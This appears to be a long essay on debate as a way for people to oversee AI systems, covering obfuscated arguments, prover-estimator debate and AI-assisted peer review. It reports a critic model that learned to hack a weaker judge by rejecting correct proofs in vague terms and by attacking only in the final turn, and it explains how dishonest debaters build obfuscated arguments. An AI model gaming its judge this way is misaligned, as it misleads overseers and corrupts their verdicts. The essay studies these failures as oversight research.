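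Anyone with a computer can show that RSA-2048 is not prime, because some tests detect a composite number without finding its factors. If an odd number N is prime, then 2 to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 15, that power is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. The honest one runs a test of this sort and proves that it never mistakes a prime for a composite. The dishonest one picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, so there is none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't tell which.

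If the judge asks the honest debater to choose a claim, the dishonest debater can split the range it covers in two and repeat the argument. The smaller of RSA-2048's two prime factors lies below the number's square root. A debater who could always tell which half contained that prime would find it after about 1,024 choices and so factor the number. Nobody can do that, so the honest debater has to guess, and a long string of guesses almost always ends in a range with no factor. The judge checks that range and finds that the dishonest debater's claim about it is true.

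The dishonest debater can also turn the complaint around and say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, without knowing which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two arguments look different. Finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor tells us almost nothing. The honest proof is also short enough to read from start to finish. A judge could learn to distrust any argument that divides up a range nobody can search.

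### Why the physics arguments were harder to spot

The physics arguments had no such giveaway. They were about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and each was a tree in which each claim rested on smaller ones. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to check every claim. Near the top of the tree, they couldn't tell which half contained it.

They also explain how to build such an argument, most clearly for formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that has an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. The first step is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one step is wrong, but nobody can tell which without settling A. The debater can split each step again using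 other unsettled statements, which gives four steps with one error among them, then eight, and 128 after seven rounds in all.

The method for building such an argument is less precise in physics. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, has an even chance of being true otherwise, and sounds like something an honest debater would say.

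Judges can't identify these arguments by their length or complexity either, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters' largest disagreement in the final claims was over whether something was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who finds the physics difficult.

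This is evidence that skilled people can build such arguments, but not of how common they would be, because the post contains examples and no success rate. In the discussion below the post, the team acknowledged that it had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some of the arguments might not have fooled a better physicist.

### A hundred steps and ten checks

Checking a few steps at random will probably miss a single error in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, exactly one step is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. If the judge checks ten steps at random and finds them all sound, the chance that the argument is flawed falls only to about 47%.

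A sound argument always passes this check. A flawed one passes 90% of the time, because the error is usually among the 90 steps that the judge didn't look at. The probability that the argument is flawed is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%

The judge has checked a tenth of the steps and should have lowered the estimated probability of a flaw by less than three percentage points. Finding 50 steps sound would lower it to 33%, and it would take 95 to get it below 5%.

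Checking steps works much better if a flawed argument needs many errors to reach its false conclusion. If ten steps were wrong instead of one, checking ten steps and finding them all sound would lower the probability of a flaw to 25%, and checking fifty would lower it to less than 0.1%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support a large argument if it is either small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it contains many.

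### What the specificity rule does here

Under the specificity rule, an honest critic of the 100-step argument has no good option. The critic can say that one of the steps is wrong, but that objection doesn't count because the judge can't check it in ten steps. If the critic names a step at random instead, the guess will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the judge will then have a reason to trust the critic less. The flawed argument therefore nearly always passes, and it is more likely to pass the better its author hides the error.

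An adequacy objection doesn't help much, because it applies equally to a sound argument of the same length. In both cases, the critic can truthfully point out that nobody has checked the other 90 steps, and the judge can confirm this at once.

Dropping the rule creates the opposite problem, because a dishonest critic can claim that a sound argument has a wrong step somewhere. If a critic makes this objection to 100 sound arguments and 100 flawed ones, a judge who ignores it and checks ten random steps of each will catch about ten of the flawed arguments and approve the other 90. A judge who accepts the objection will reject all 200. A critic that gains whenever the judge rejects the work has an incentive to object every time, which makes it as uninformative as the critic who distrusts every proof.

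*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes training runs in which something close to this happened. One copy of a model solved competition mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions, earning a reward when a weaker judge rejected them. The critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh general terms, such as "not sufficient as a proof", and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge was swayed more slowly. These results come from a single run of each setup, so the details could easily differ in another.

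The solver's accuracy still kept improving. If the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, right answers get the solver more reward on average, even if it usually loses. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about their own training runs. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, so a deceptive critic can still have been useful. This is a fair defence when the verdict is used only as a training signal, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a particular proof is right.

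A judge could tell the two situations apart if the honest author could show that the critic would have found an error if there were one. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why the author may not be able to show this. The claim may be false, the author may not know whether it is true, or the author may know it from long experience that they can't convey to the judge. An experienced physicist may sense that one way of setting up a problem is reliable and another is likely to lead to errors, but a judge without that experience has only the physicist's word for it.

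### Writing out every step

One remedy is to make the author write down everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose a protocol that works in three steps:

1. The author writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, and rejects the argument if the step is wrong.

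For example, an AI system might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It would record its judgement on every study, such as whether the methods were clearly flawed, and the critic would dispute one of those judgements.

This protocol applies the specificity rule very strictly, because the critic must give the error's location, and here the rule provably works. An honest critic can go through the written steps one by one until it finds the error. The protocol is doubly efficient because it saves effort for both the human judge and the honest AI system. The judge needs only a fixed number of checks, however long the argument is. The honest system needs little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with vastly more.

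The drawback is that arguments become much longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, explains that an AI system may reach its answer through learned shortcuts that no person can judge. Suppose it takes 100 such shortcuts, and each becomes 100 steps when written out for a person. The full argument then has 10,000 steps. With more layers of shortcuts, it soon becomes too long for anyone to produce.

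Expanding only the shortcut that the critic disputes takes 200 steps in this example instead of 10,000. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review where this approach can work well. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the calculation, and the critic disputes one call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version is running, without understanding the rest of the code.

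But the critic had to know where to look at every stage. If neither side knows which of the 100 shortcuts is wrong, the critic can't choose one to expand, and the obfuscated argument works again.

### Making the author find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, changes who must locate the flaw. The author becomes a prover, who breaks the claim into subclaims. The critic becomes an estimator, who only assigns probabilities to the subclaims and never has to pick out a wrong one.

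Before the first round, the prover gives its answer to the question and the estimator says how likely the claim is to be true. The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with its answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
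3. The estimator says how likely every combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. The protocol works out whether these numbers fit the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. If they don't, the prover gains when it predicted the direction of the error and loses when it predicted the opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement settles whether the remaining claim is true. The prover's score in each round is

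weight × direction × (outcome − estimator's probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

The steps of the earlier flawed 100-step argument can all be subclaims in one round. An honest estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0%. Its estimate for the steps is that exactly one is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step is therefore 99% likely to be right, but the chance that they are all right is 0%, which is consistent with the estimate for the conclusion.

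The prover now has to find fault with one of these numbers. Suppose it picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and a person checks the step. The prover gains 0.01 if the step is sound, which happens 99 times out of 100, and loses 0.99 if the step is wrong. On average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so the average is still zero. The prover can expect to gain only if it knows where the error is, so the estimator wins when neither side can find the flaw.

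So a specific, checkable claim is still required, but the author now has to make it, by saying which probability is wrong and in which direction. The critic also has to express its doubt as numbers that are consistent with one another, and a person may check any of them.

A real debate would have to spread the 100 steps over several rounds. In the proof, the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

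### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest estimator can try the same move against a sound argument. It says that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, gives each step a 99% probability of being correct, and rejects the conclusion. Each probability is too low by only one percentage point, so the prover earns very little by pointing this out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only to arguments in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. They call this stability. Let z be the list of true answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a list drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. M is the rule that works out the main claim from the subclaims. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero,

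whenever P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε

If the estimator is off by at most ε on each subclaim, it is off by at most ρ times ε on the conclusion, so an argument with a small ρ is robust to the estimator's errors on subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 40 out of 60 did. To deny the majority, an estimator must assume that at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If it spreads that doubt evenly, it gives each of the 40 a 25% chance of being wrong. That is the least doubt per study that can completely overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. An estimator that doubts each study by only 1% can shift the conclusion by at most 4%.

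The 100-step argument is unstable because it needs every step. Doubting each step by 1% is enough to overturn the conclusion completely, which makes ρ 100. Any argument with q subclaims is stable if ρ can be as large as q, but then the protocol loses its advantage over a critic who picks subclaims at random, so ρ needs to be much smaller than q. For a given ρ, this favors a large q, but the number of subclaims has to be limited because the estimator's work grows very quickly with q.

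The definition dates from July 2026 and corrects a mistake in an earlier version that had also led to an error in the main theorem. The old definition limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given that others are true. The new one limits errors in the probability of each subclaim by itself. For example, in the dishonest estimator's story about the 100 steps, step 100 is 99% likely to be right by itself, but it must be wrong if the first 99 are right.

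### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. Let V be the prover's total score and d the depth of the debate, which is the number of times the protocol can break a claim down.

Completeness means that an honest prover can win. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can secure an average score of

E[V] ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, however much computing power that estimator has. This works because later rounds carry more weight. An estimator that lies at the start must eventually contradict itself or the human judge, and what it loses at that point outweighs everything it gained before.

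Soundness means that lying doesn't pay. For every prover there is an estimator, with computing needs not too far above the prover's, that holds the prover's average score over all questions to

E[V] ≤ P(prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin of error. This holds even when the argument is unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims. Stability therefore only affects whether true conclusions get through, and false ones gain nothing from the lack of it.

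The margins can be very thin. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0031 plus η, so η has to be below about 0.0008 to separate the two. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is more than 1.6 million in this case. A proof of this kind may greatly overstate the size an estimator needs in practice, but the guarantee weakens quickly as debates get deeper.

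The proof also gives developers no practical way to build the estimator. It shows that a good one exists by repeatedly correcting an estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. Developers would have to hope that training finds one. Even then, the guarantee covers average scores, not the verdict in any one debate.

### True conclusions that the protocol rejects

The protocol fails to accept a true conclusion if every argument the prover can produce for it is unstable. Long mathematical proofs are the obvious example, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. But the prover needs only one stable argument, so it may be able to find a different one. For example, a programmer can't easily defend a complicated program line by line, but can supply many tests that together make it likely the program works, even if a few of them prove little.

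It can also reject conclusions that the prover knows to be true but can't break into questions it knows the answers to. Barnes and Christiano think that in many cases an expert is right to be 90% confident but couldn't write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An AI system that has learned from millions of examples may often be in that position.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these losses because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That seems right for law or medicine, but much less so for mathematics, where each step can be exact. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check in Lean, and keeping debate for vaguer matters. Software could then check all 100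 steps, though the formal statement would still have to match the author's claim.

### Objections and a first test

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it solved her problem. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about the earlier version, she wrote that the protocol doesn't handle the examples from 2020. It was already accepted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to do this without also rejecting honest arguments with the same structure. Even with the corrected definition, the protocol excludes honest arguments in which every step has to be right.

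She saw two reasons for hope. Stable arguments may be more common than her experiments suggested, because her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Someone may also find a protocol for determining whether the debaters would have spotted any flaw that existed. Mathematicians can usually judge quickly whether a lemma about a primality test is right, but they have no similar intuition about whether a number has a factor in a given range.

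Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it can steer the debate in ways that the estimator can't defend against. This assumption rules out using a weaker, trusted model to criticise a stronger one that is not yet trusted.

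Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. If people systematically rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable, the prover can choose subclaims that exploit this bias. The estimator then loses points either for disagreeing with the human judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue and said it needs separate work.

The first attempt to train models with the protocol failed, but the failure provides little evidence about obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small Llama models as prover and estimator, larger models in place of the human judge, and questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the original question, and the estimator gave nearly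 every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, not merely to scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because their largest model had 8 billion parameters and they kept the debates shallow, both of which they list as limitations. They also didn't plant any hidden flaws, so they never tested the protocol on the problem it was designed to solve.

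Researchers don't yet know how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, another commenter on the 2025 post, proposed investigating this with a debate in which both debaters can see a textbook proof, but the judge can't. They argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. The dishonest debater can describe a different, valid proof, so the honest one has to appeal to what mathematicians would find natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

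## What peer review shows

Conferences and journals asked human reviewers for specific objections long before AI critics existed, so peer review is the longest trial of something like the specificity rule. ACL Rolling Review's guidelines list 16 shortcuts that reviewers commonly take, such as dismissing a paper as "not novel" without naming similar earlier work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly for vague or superficial criticism. But authors also like to discredit unfavorable reviews, so the figure reflects their annoyance as well as reviewers' errors.

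The norm spares authors from having to prove that nobody has done the same work. But it applies only to what reviewers write. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, also asks every reviewer to score the paper from 1 to 10. A reviewer who can't explain a suspicion can leave it out of the text and still give a low score, which the judge sees. ICLR therefore doesn't apply the strict version of the specificity rule.

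### Sending vague comments back

Thakkar and colleagues tested a mild version of the rule during peer review for the ICLR 2025 conference. Their tool checked each review against the paper for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then privately sent the reviewer suggestions for improving the review.

Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the feedback. Two drafted suggestions separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed anything inaccurate, unclear or petty, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that, for example, only restated the reviewer's comment. The reviewer received three or four suggestions on average, about an hour after posting the review, and could ignore them all.

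Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback, and most of the rest were already good enough without it. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the 26.6% excludes selected reviews that received no feedback. But even if reviewers updated none of those, the rate across all selected reviews would be 22.4%, more than double the control group's.

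Updated reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. However, Thakkar and colleagues drew these cases from reviewers who had taken up more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result applies to reviewers who cooperate. The new versions were also longer, which may have influenced the preference, since people in the experiment described earlier rated padded reviews more highly.

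It is harder to tell whether reviewers made their vague concerns more specific or deleted them. The growth in length suggests they made them more specific. But Thakkar and colleagues counted suggestions that visibly shaped the new text, so their count would probably miss a reviewer who dropped a vague comment. Three before-and-after examples in the paper are more revealing than the totals.

In the first case, a reviewer objected that three theorems needed a strong assumption called interpolation. The tool prompted the reviewer to explain why that was a problem for this paper. The reviewer then cited two earlier papers that went beyond the assumption, acknowledged that the authors had explained when it holds, and called the issue a direction for future research. These changes made the objection much easier to check and much less damaging.

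In the second, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The reviewer may have meant this all along, or may have been replacing an objection that had failed.

In the third case, a reviewer complained that the paper covered only image classification. The tool offered two sample questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The comment became more specific only because Claude supplied the detail.

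Asking for specifics can draw out a reviewer's reasons, but it can also produce detail unrelated to the original concern. The trial didn't measure whether the revised comments were correct. Demanding more from a critic can create errors. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI code reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, but 16.0% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix.

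The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be chance. Scores also changed by about the same amount on average in both groups. Area chairs may already have been discounting vague comments, or the reviews may have changed too little to matter, since reviewers took up only 17.7% of all suggestions. A reviewer could also make a complaint more specific, or drop it, without changing the score.

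But the acceptance rate is a crude measure. If sharper reviews led chairs to reject ten weak papers and accept ten good ones in their place, the rate wouldn't change. Testing whether specific comments lead to better decisions would require an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

A second trial also found little effect, though it tested AI assistance in general. The International Conference on Machine Learning randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a policy that allowed limited use of AI and others to one that banned it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports near-zero effects on decisions, scores and reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, which would have made any difference between the groups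 look smaller.

### An official AI reviewer

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper in full review at its 2026 conference an official AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar each. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no score or recommendation, so they could affect a decision only through the points they raised.

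The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The story stage covered the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim. The system could check results by running code and could search the web for related papers. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for unsupported claims and other faults, and revised it.

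Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 questionnaires, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. They rated statements about the reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that the respondent hadn't considered. AI reviews did worse on three of the nine criteria, including overemphasis on minor issues, where the gap was 0.38. The survey was optional, so respondents may not be typical, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

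Reviewers and chairs saw AI and human reviews as complementary. Of those who rated an AI review, 46.6% agreed it had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviewer judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, and they also complained about nitpicking. However, when Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 AI reviews, they found only one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. A reviewer can therefore cite earlier work with almost no errors and still be poor at judging whether a paper adds anything important to it.

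To measure what the system caught, Biswas and colleagues had a newer model plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Another model then judged whether each review explicitly identified the planted error. The table compares the stage designed to catch that kind of error, the final review, and a review from a single prompt.

| Kind of planted error | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the matching stage | Caught in the final review |
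|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |

Looking for particular kinds of error helps. *FLAWS* cites earlier evidence from a 2023 study by Liu and Shah, in which models found flaws better when asked for errors than when asked for a general review.

Significance is the only row in which the final review did worse than the matching stage. That stage caught about 82 of the 154 planted errors, while the final review mentioned about 69, so the system left out at least 13 flaws it had already caught. The check for unsupported claims may well have removed them, since it is hard to prove that a paper's significance is overstated. If so, a filter much like the specificity rule removed true objections. But the system may instead have lost them earlier, when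 it condensed the findings of five stages into one review.

Even these tests probably overstate how well AI reviewers judge significance. The planted errors were edits to particular passages, but a paper can be unimportant even if every sentence in it is correct.

### Counterexamples to published theorems

AI critics do much better when they can produce something that proves the author wrong, such as a counterexample to a theorem. A mathematician can often check the counterexample without reading the proof.

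In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large search for errors in papers that mathematicians had posted online. He and his colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems and look for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
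|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Edge: a gap in the wording, though the intent is clear | 28% | 22% |
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |

In the earlier period, the search found about 39 papers with a major error, which is valuable to anyone who planned to build on them. The specificity rule is meant to encourage this kind of finding.

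Gehrunger thinks errors probably fell because authors ran an AI check themselves before posting. Another possible reason is that more of the recent papers contain AI-generated arguments, where errors may be harder for a model to spot. The later sample is also small, with only two major errors, so the exact rate is uncertain.

If authors are fixing the flaws the model finds, a clean result will become less informative about flaws the model can't find. A counterexample search also can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists, or show whether a theorem is worth proving.

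The search also found that 383 of the earlier papers had only a minor or edge-case problem, about ten times as many as the 39 that had a major one. All these objections are true, specific and checkable, so the specificity rule doesn't help a judge separate the papers that need serious work from those that need a small correction or a clearer sentence.

### What a panel of models misses

A conference could use several AI reviewers in the hope that one would catch what another missed. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tests this with up to eight models from different families on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human reviewer's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses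 that human reviewers raised.

The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors. A second reviewer is much less useful if it tends to be wrong about the same papers as the first. Mueller tried six remedies, including instructions not to conform and a more varied set of models, but none both made the reviewers' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores.

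Some of the missed weaknesses may not have been real. The study takes human reviews as its standard, and human reviewers make mistakes. Its main measure of omissions also leaves out problems that only the models noticed, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out. A figure of 33% to 47% therefore doesn't mean the panels missed that share of all real flaws.

In another part of the study, nine AI models acted as the chair and recommended a decision on each paper. According to Newsroom America, all nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, but on only 5.8% when they read human ones. This suggests the human reviews contained information the AI reviews lacked. But the comparison favours the human reviews, because the real chairs had used them to make their decisions.

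Pooling works better for errors in mathematics. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test on 200 mathematics papers with 717 known issues. Eleven models together found 90% of the issues. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, found every known issue in 46% of the papers. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but a likely reason for the higher rate is that an error in a formula doesn't depend on who reads it, while the weaknesses in an ordinary review often depend on what the reviewer thinks the paper should have achieved.

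Even in mathematics, the models had trouble judging how much an issue mattered. For only 12% of papers, GPT-6 Astra found every issue and got each one's description and severity right. *K2-Horizon* also reports that the models were weak at checking whether a paper's text claims more than its mathematics supports. That is an adequacy objection, since the introduction can overstate the results even when every formula is right.

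### Specific comments about the wrong things

AI reviewers often criticize specific points far from a paper's main argument. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) examined 2,000 papers from four conferences. The latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix. Human reviewers drew 8.4% of theirs from it, and these mostly concerned the presentation or material related to the core idea. The models raised fine technical details that weren't central to the paper's contribution.

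An appendix's settings, derivations and extra results give a critic many definite claims to check. A model that has learned to give precise objections may look there for the same reason CriticGPT quoted harmless lines when the search made it quote again. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they see signs that human reviewers at ICLR, who for years took only about 6% to 10% of their criticisms from the appendix, have begun to take more from it.

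The complaint that AI reviewers neglect novelty is older. King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) cites Shin and colleagues' 2025 study of blind spots in AI reviews for the concern that AI fails to recognise or reward novelty. The AAAI survey suggests that better models and a literature search did not remove the problem. To judge novelty, a reviewer has to compare a paper with a whole field and decide whether its differences from earlier work matter.

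An AI reviewer's score can also fail to reflect a paper's flaws. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), researchers changed five numbers in the text of each paper so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. For every AI reviewer, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the overall scores barely fell. The researchers took this to mean that the reviewers saw the errors but didn't count them against the paper. Some reviewers may have missed the errors, though, because the measure also counts reviews that copy a wrong number into their summary without noticing the contradiction. Either way, a chair who relied on the scores would have had almost no warning of the errors.

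A better procedure can make some objections to overclaiming specific. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes an AI auditor that first lists what a paper did not test, then examines every sentence that mentions something on the list or makes a universal claim. If the study used only simple classifiers, for instance, the auditor looks for sentences about classifiers in general. People had identified five overreaching sentences in five AI-written papers. The auditor caught four of them, compared with three without the list, and did not raise more false alarms than before.

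Five papers are far too few to show how well this works, but the method is sensible. It replaces the complaint that "the conclusions are too strong" with a sentence from the paper and a test the authors didn't run. It doesn't help with a paper whose claims are accurate but unimportant.

### AI reviews against the best human ones

King and Worthington argue that AI reviews are now better than human ones on every measure they could construct. They compared 134 human reviews of 124 academic papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high quality.

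GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. Both preferred the AI reviews by wide margins. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers and found that the proportion of incorrect claims was about a third as high in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to both AI and human judges of reviews. An AI judge may reason like the reviewer even if another company built it. The editors couldn't properly assess a review's scientific depth because they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would.

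King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge was just responding to the prose. But the judge and the AI reviewer can also agree on which faults are worth mentioning, and rewriting a review doesn't test for that. Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree with one another too much. If AI judges share the AI reviewers' preferences, they will tend to overrate AI reviews.

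The task also favoured thorough reviews. RapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful to the author, and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. GPT-5.5 then scored the reviews on a list of topics relevant to each paper. A reviewer who identified the one fatal problem and wrote little else would probably score badly, even if an editor needed to know only about that problem to make a decision.

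Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria without knowing which were which. Differences between models and between fields may explain some of the disagreement.

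The rapidPeer study is good evidence that a strong model can give authors more advice, and more accurate advice, than a well-paid expert. It is much weaker evidence that such a model can identify which papers an editor should publish. An author revising a draft can use 30 specific comments and skip the ones that don't help, but an editor deciding whether to publish needs to know which comments matter. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, similarly accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but argues that decisions still need an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers.

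### Thirty comments and a reply to each

At many journals, authors must answer every point a reviewer raises, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Li has seen AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. He thinks a long review that misses the core scientific issues is far worse for the author than one that asks for a lot of work on something important.

Suppose one of 30 review comments says the central experiment can't distinguish the authors' explanation from a simpler one. The other 29 ask for missing settings, clearer labels and extra checks that wouldn't change the conclusion. If each reply takes two hours, the authors spend 58 of their 60 hours on the minor points. They can then send the editor a long letter in which they fully resolve those 29 comments and answer the one about the central experiment with a paragraph of discussion. A hurried editor may think they have dealt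 with nearly everything.

The specificity rule does not prevent this, because all 30 comments pass it. It could make the problem worse, since the 29 small points are easier to check than the large one. A judge who gave more weight to comments that were easier to confirm would give the least weight to the one about the central experiment.

OpenAI's formula for its code reviewer handles small points better. When an objection is certainly correct, the formula reduces to S − V, the time the judge saves minus the time it takes to verify the objection. A true objection that saves five minutes and takes ten to verify isn't worth raising. But the formula doesn't include the author's time. In peer review, a chair may confirm in one minute that a paper lacks an extra experiment, while the author needs a month to run it. If R is the time the author needs to respond, the objection is worth raising only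 when S is greater than V + R.

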